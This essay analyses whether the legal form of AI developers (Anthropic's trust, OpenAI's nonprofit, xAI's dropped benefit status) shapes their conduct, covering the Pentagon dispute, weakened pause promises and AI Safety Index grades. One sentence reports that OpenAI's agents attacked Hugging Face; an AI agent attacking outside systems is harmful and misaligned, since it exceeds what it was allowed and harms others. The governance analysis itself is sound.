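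Several US states sold their Unilever securities, other people organised boycotts, and the two sides ended up in court. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. The directors had wanted to stop the licensee's sales in Israel and the territories under Israeli control, but their actions led Unilever in 2022 to give the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream there permanently.

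Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023. The directors who dismissed Altman nearly destroyed the company's value, all but one of them lost their seats, and several of the most safety-minded researchers later left. This reading fits what happened better than it fits why the directors acted. Toner and McCauley testified that they acted because they could not trust what Altman told them, and a board with no mission might also dismiss a chief executive for that reason.

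Ben & Jerry's is also an imperfect comparison because its guardians controlled the mission while Unilever controlled the business, so each could sabotage the other. Anthropic's trustees choose directors who oversee the whole company and must deal with the financial consequences of their decisions. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that three cases are very few. Fried has also been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses.

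Still, if the trust's directors shelved a model on weak evidence, Anthropic's best researchers might leave for a less careful developer and build something similar there. Fried and Reiter also doubt that guardians at one or two companies do society much good, because rivals without guardians will take the opportunities those companies turn down.

In May 2026, they thought Anthropic's failsafe, which they call a "kill switch", had reduced the danger that the trustees posed to investors. It also made the trustees less able to protect the public. The listing seems to have changed who holds the failsafe. If founders and employees can now overrule the trust, public investors are as exposed to the trustees' decisions as OpenAI's investors are to the Foundation's. The buyers did not seem very worried, since the shares rose from $83 to close at $88.91 on 20 November.

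### Do the founders answer to anyone?

A fair criticism of the Class F share is that shareholders cannot remove the founders. The founders choose three directors and decide almost every general vote. Mowshowitz expects them to run Anthropic until enough of them leave and the trust takes over.

Anthropic's founders are less secure than Musk is at SpaceX, where nobody can dismiss him without his consent. Their vote does not elect a majority of the board. Four directors chosen by the trust could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, and holding Class F shares would not entitle him to get the job back. On paper, this is a real check on the founders that Meta lacks.

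The difficulty is that a dismissal might be reversed. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, he returned only after nearly all of the staff threatened to resign. If Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly, Anthropic's founders and employees could respond to a dismissal by voting to overrule the trust, without giving up their jobs or finding another company willing to hire them all. The founders, whom the trust is meant to restrain, would cast a large part of that vote.

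One argument for giving employees this power is that they know more than the trustees about how the company handles dangerous models, and many joined because of its mission. They could act against trustees who became careless or tried to use Anthropic for their own political ends. They could also refuse to side with the founders, so a founder who wanted to abandon safety for profit could not remove the trust's powers alone. The arrangement protects the mission best when employees judge the trustees independently of their managers, so loyalty to a popular chief executive would weaken it.

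### What public shareholders change

The public offering raised about $81.3 billion, or $93.5 billion with the extra shares the banks had an option to buy. Anthropic sold another $26 billion of stock privately to seven companies: Google, NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Five of them already supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity. All seven bought Class N shares, which have no vote on general matters. Amazon and Google, which own about 14.6% and 13.4% of the company before counting the banks' extra shares, also hold Class N.

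Large partners have other ways to press their interests. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. Broadcom finances some of the equipment it supplies to Anthropic and now owns about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares. Zinner points out that suppliers' contracts give them rights their shares do not, but that this does not show any supplier has used those rights to pressure the company. A revenue target would still give managers a reason to oppose a delay, even if Google never mentioned it.

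Small shareholders have neither contracts of this kind nor votes that can change the outcome. Danone's investors could press its board into removing Emmanuel Faber, but Anthropic's could not threaten to replace any director. As a "controlled company", Anthropic may also opt out of some Nasdaq rules, such as the requirement that most directors be independent. Its shareholders mainly gain legal protections, through the same regular disclosures and rights to sue that OpenAI's shareholders would get from a listing.

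The share price may affect the trust more than any of these rights do. Many employees own Anthropic stock, and they can now see every day how much a delayed model or a public argument with the trustees costs them. If the trustees caused the price to fall, some of the employees who lost money could use their votes to help overrule them.

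## Does legal form change what AI companies do?

Rules about who elects a company's directors matter to the public only if they change what the company does. A fair test would compare many AI developers that differ in legal form but are otherwise alike. No such group exists, because Anthropic and OpenAI are the only leading developers that are public-benefit corporations (PBCs) and the only ones with guardian bodies.

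Founders who already worry about dangerous AI are more likely to choose a legal form with a public purpose, so a public-benefit corporation may be careful because of its founders rather than its charter. Comparing one company before and after a change of form partly avoids this problem, since its leaders often stay the same, but its rivals and technology change in the meantime.

Decisions to delay or restrict a model are harder to observe than releases. Zico Kolter's committee at OpenAI asked for two delays, but outsiders do not know for which models. Companies also have a reason to publicise only the delays and restrictions that make them look good. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos, a model that found thousands of unknown software flaws, is one of the few public examples in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

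### xAI's year as a benefit corporation

Elon Musk's xAI became a benefit corporation in April 2023, a month after it was incorporated in Nevada. According to The Decoder, its stated purpose did not mention AI and was only the broad benefit to society and the environment that Nevada requires of every benefit corporation.

xAI gave up the status in May 2024 without announcing it. The Future of Life Institute records that the company still called itself a benefit corporation when it sued OpenAI that November, and did so again in court in May 2025. The same month, Fortune listed xAI among the AI companies that had chosen the form. The exit became widely known only in August 2025, after a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology found the company's filings. Even Musk's lawyer seems not to have known, according to a summary of CNBC's reporting on Dailymotion.

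xAI suffered no visible harm from dropping its public-benefit status, which had been little burden to keep. According to the same summary, the company never published the annual report that Nevada requires. Its safety policy did not obviously get worse after the change. It released a draft safety framework in February 2025 and a fuller version in August, both after it had dropped the status.

xAI had no nonprofit parent or independent trust to defend its public purpose. The case therefore counts against relying on a purpose in the charter alone, but says little about companies with a guardian body.

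### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025. Until its dispute with the department, it was the only AI company cleared for confidential military use, according to DW. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use its model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

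In February 2026, after the talks failed, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which allowed the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to back down.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two legal powers. In March, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked one of the designations (AP, *U.S. judge blocks Pentagon’s ‘Orwellian notion’*, 2026). In August, the court ruled that this designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026).

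On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority said the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national-security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On this reasoning, a developer gives the government stronger grounds for excluding it when its promise to restrict its models is more credible.

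OpenAI, by contrast, made a new deal to supply the US Defense Department after Anthropic's dispute with the department began. Anthropic told the court that it stood to lose millions of dollars in government and private contracts, according to JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026).

Anthropic's refusal was also limited. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their models, but they reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, an interviewer asked Amodei about Claude's possible role in an American strike on an Iranian school, which reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used Claude, but that the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

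Legal scholars disagree about whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's structures explain their different responses to the government. In an abstract posted on LexBlog, Goldblatt argues that OpenAI had the more elaborate structure for protecting its mission but did not visibly resist the government. Goldblatt attributes Anthropic's visible resistance to its leader's willingness to risk the company's survival.

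Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg argue that legal form does matter in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026). They say Anthropic's business is itself supposed to carry out the mission, so the company has to justify a military contract on its own merits. Since the recapitalisation, OpenAI's profits can pay for its Foundation's charitable work, so OpenAI can defend a Pentagon contract as a source of money for curing diseases, even if the contract does nothing for AI safety.

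This better explains how each company could justify its choice than why they chose differently. Eldar and Ørberg cite no vote or instruction from Anthropic's trustees. They also note that OpenAI negotiated with the Pentagon over safety constraints, so the companies may have differed less in their aims than in how much they would give up for them. OpenAI's stricter rule for safety decisions did not visibly lead it to refuse the contract, though the company may have treated the contract as ordinary business rather than a safety decision.

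Anthropic described its limits on military use as part of its commitment to the public. As with the delayed model discussed earlier, PBC law may have made these limits easier to explain without making the company more likely to adopt them.

### Promises to pause

A promise to stop developing a dangerous model is a harder test than a single contract, because a company that keeps it could lose its place among the leading developers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all made some version of this promise in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they will manage severe risks, and all four have since weakened it.

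| Developer | Earlier promise | Later version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | To pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could not follow its own safety procedures (2023) | To delay as needed, but only until it no longer believes it has a significant lead (2026) |
| OpenAI | To deploy only models whose risk, after safeguards, was "medium" or lower | To halt development of a model with "critical" capabilities until it has specified safeguards, though it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones (April 2025) |
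| Google DeepMind | To put development or deployment on hold if safeguards fell behind | First that it "may" do so, then no commitment to pause |
| Meta | To stop developing a model at the critical risk level, and not to release one at the high level | To develop or deploy such models "with mitigations" |

These companies have very different legal forms. When Anthropic changed its policy, a trust had the power to elect most of its directors. OpenAI changed its framework six months before the recapitalisation, when its agreements with investors still put the mission ahead of profit in every decision. Google and Meta had no comparable obligation and moved in the same direction.

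Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk depends on what several developers do, so it could be counterproductive for one to adopt strict safeguards regardless of its rivals. Someone sincerely committed to Anthropic's mission might accept that argument. But if every developer reasons this way, none will stop first. One of the institute's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

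The revision therefore does not prove that Anthropic cares less about safety. Anthropic's stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, could support either keeping the old promise or dropping it. A trustee could not easily show that the change violated this purpose, which limits how far such a broad purpose can bind a company.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also endorsed the option of a coordinated slowdown or pause, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support one. According to the Future of Life Institute, all these proposals depend on several companies in different countries stopping at the same time under terms they can verify. No company has promised to move first. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the voluntary system has begun to weaken and that governments have not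 yet built a lasting replacement.

The wording of a framework can also be misleading. In its 2025 framework, xAI promises to "fully shut down the relevant system" in some circumstances. This sounds stricter than much of what its rivals now promise, but the institute's reviewers found no procedure linking xAI's risk thresholds to its model release decisions.

### The AI Safety Index

The July 2026 edition of the institute's index makes a broader comparison, grading nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff collected public documents and sent each company a survey, which five completed. Seven experts then assigned letter grades, each grading only the areas that matched their expertise. The institute averaged their grades for each area and then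 averaged the six areas.

No company received higher than a C+. The table gives the published scores, where an A is 4 and an F is 0, and a second average that leaves out governance. The second average is less precise because it was calculated from the published letter grades.

| Developer | Legal form in mid-2026 | Published score | Average without governance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust | 2.66 | 2.46 |
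| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit | 2.28 | 2.12 |
| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary corporation | 2.01 | 2.00 |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| Z.ai | Ordinary company | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Ordinary company | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| xAI | Part of an ordinary corporation; benefit corporation until May 2024 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek | Ordinary company | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Mistral | Ordinary company | 0.33 | 0.14 |

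The two PBCs score highest, averaging 2.47 compared with 0.93 for the other seven companies. If legal form had nothing to do with the grades, the two PBCs would take the top two places by chance one time in 36. But four of the lower-scoring companies are Chinese or French. Chinese developers rarely publish voluntary commitments, and the institute warns that this makes a fair comparison difficult. Among the five American-owned developers, the two PBCs would take the top two places by chance one time in ten.

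Ordinary corporations also differ greatly from one another. Google DeepMind scored only 0.27 points below OpenAI but 1.36 points above xAI. The institute's staff also rated the quality of companies' whistleblowing policies out of 10, giving Anthropic 5.7, Google 5.6 and OpenAI 5.4. Anthropic and OpenAI differ from each other too, with Anthropic endorsing California's SB 53 and OpenAI opposing it.

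The comparison could be circular, because one of the 37 indicators is the company's structure, and a PBC could score better simply for being one. The effect on the total is probably small. Structure is one of four governance indicators, and governance is one of six areas, so structure would make up about 4% of the overall score (1/4 × 1/6) if the experts weighted the indicators equally. They could choose their own weights, but the PBCs still come first when governance is left out. OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind then shrinks to 0.12 points, which is too small to mean much.

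The institute also told its experts that PBC status creates "legally binding constraints" that can override financial pressure, which overstates what Delaware's law requires. Experts who accepted this description may have read a PBC's other promises more generously.

The index also measures what companies disclose better than what they do, because the institute cannot verify most of their claims. OpenAI ranked highest for risk assessment in that edition, but the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

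### Form, convictions or commercial position

Three explanations could account for these differences, and they make different predictions about what happens when safety becomes expensive.

| Explanation | Prediction when safety is expensive | Evidence for | Evidence against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal form | Companies with a guardian body accept losses that others avoid, whoever leads them | Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms; the PBCs' higher grades | OpenAI's Pentagon deal; weaker pause promises at both PBCs |
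| Leaders' convictions | Conduct depends on who leads the company and changes when its leaders do | Amodei's refusal; Meta's improvement after a change of leadership | Anthropic's weaker pause promise |
| Commercial position | Companies keep promises they can afford and drop those that would help rivals overtake them | Weaker pause promises at all four companies | Anthropic's refusal, which put its lead in military work at risk |

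The changes to the pause promises are the best evidence on whether legal form matters, because four companies with different forms and leaders changed their promises in the same direction. Anthropic and OpenAI both made the new conditions depend on what their competitors do, as the commercial explanation would predict. Leaders who sincerely feared a less careful rival might have written the same conditions, so the evidence counts more strongly against legal form as an explanation than against leaders' convictions.

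The Pentagon dispute is more dramatic but harder to interpret, because Anthropic and OpenAI differ in leadership and commercial position as well as structure. Anthropic had the most military business to lose, while OpenAI had a chance to win it. The dispute does show that a leading developer will sometimes accept a serious loss. In hindsight Anthropic could afford it, since investors paid $93.5 billion for its shares nine months later, but nobody could have been sure of that in February.

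Meta provides slight evidence that leaders matter. It rose from sixth place to fourth in the index without changing its legal form, and the reviewers noticed that it took the risks of advanced AI more seriously after a leadership reshuffle. But its grade rose only from a D to a D+, and Mark Zuckerberg controlled the company throughout. At xAI, the reviewers found a gap between the company's conduct and the statements of its founder, Musk, who had personally supported SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill.

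Anthropic's record suggests that whether a company will accept a loss depends on the size and kind of loss. The same leaders who gave up a $200 million contract would not keep an unconditional promise to pause. Losing the contract hurt the company but left it free to keep building more capable models, which a long pause would have prevented. Leaders may therefore accept some losses out of conviction but refuse those that would stop the company from competing, though this is a lot to infer from one company.

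Legal form could still matter by protecting leaders who are willing to lose money. Anthropic's investors could not easily have forced Amodei out over the Pentagon dispute. But Zuckerberg and Musk are even safer from their investors, and neither needs a public-benefit corporation for that. This kind of protection also helps careless leaders just as much.

A change of leadership at Anthropic would be a better test. If a less cautious chief executive took over and the directors appointed by the trust still made the company turn down profitable but dangerous work, legal form would be the most likely explanation. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023 but could not prevent his return within a week.
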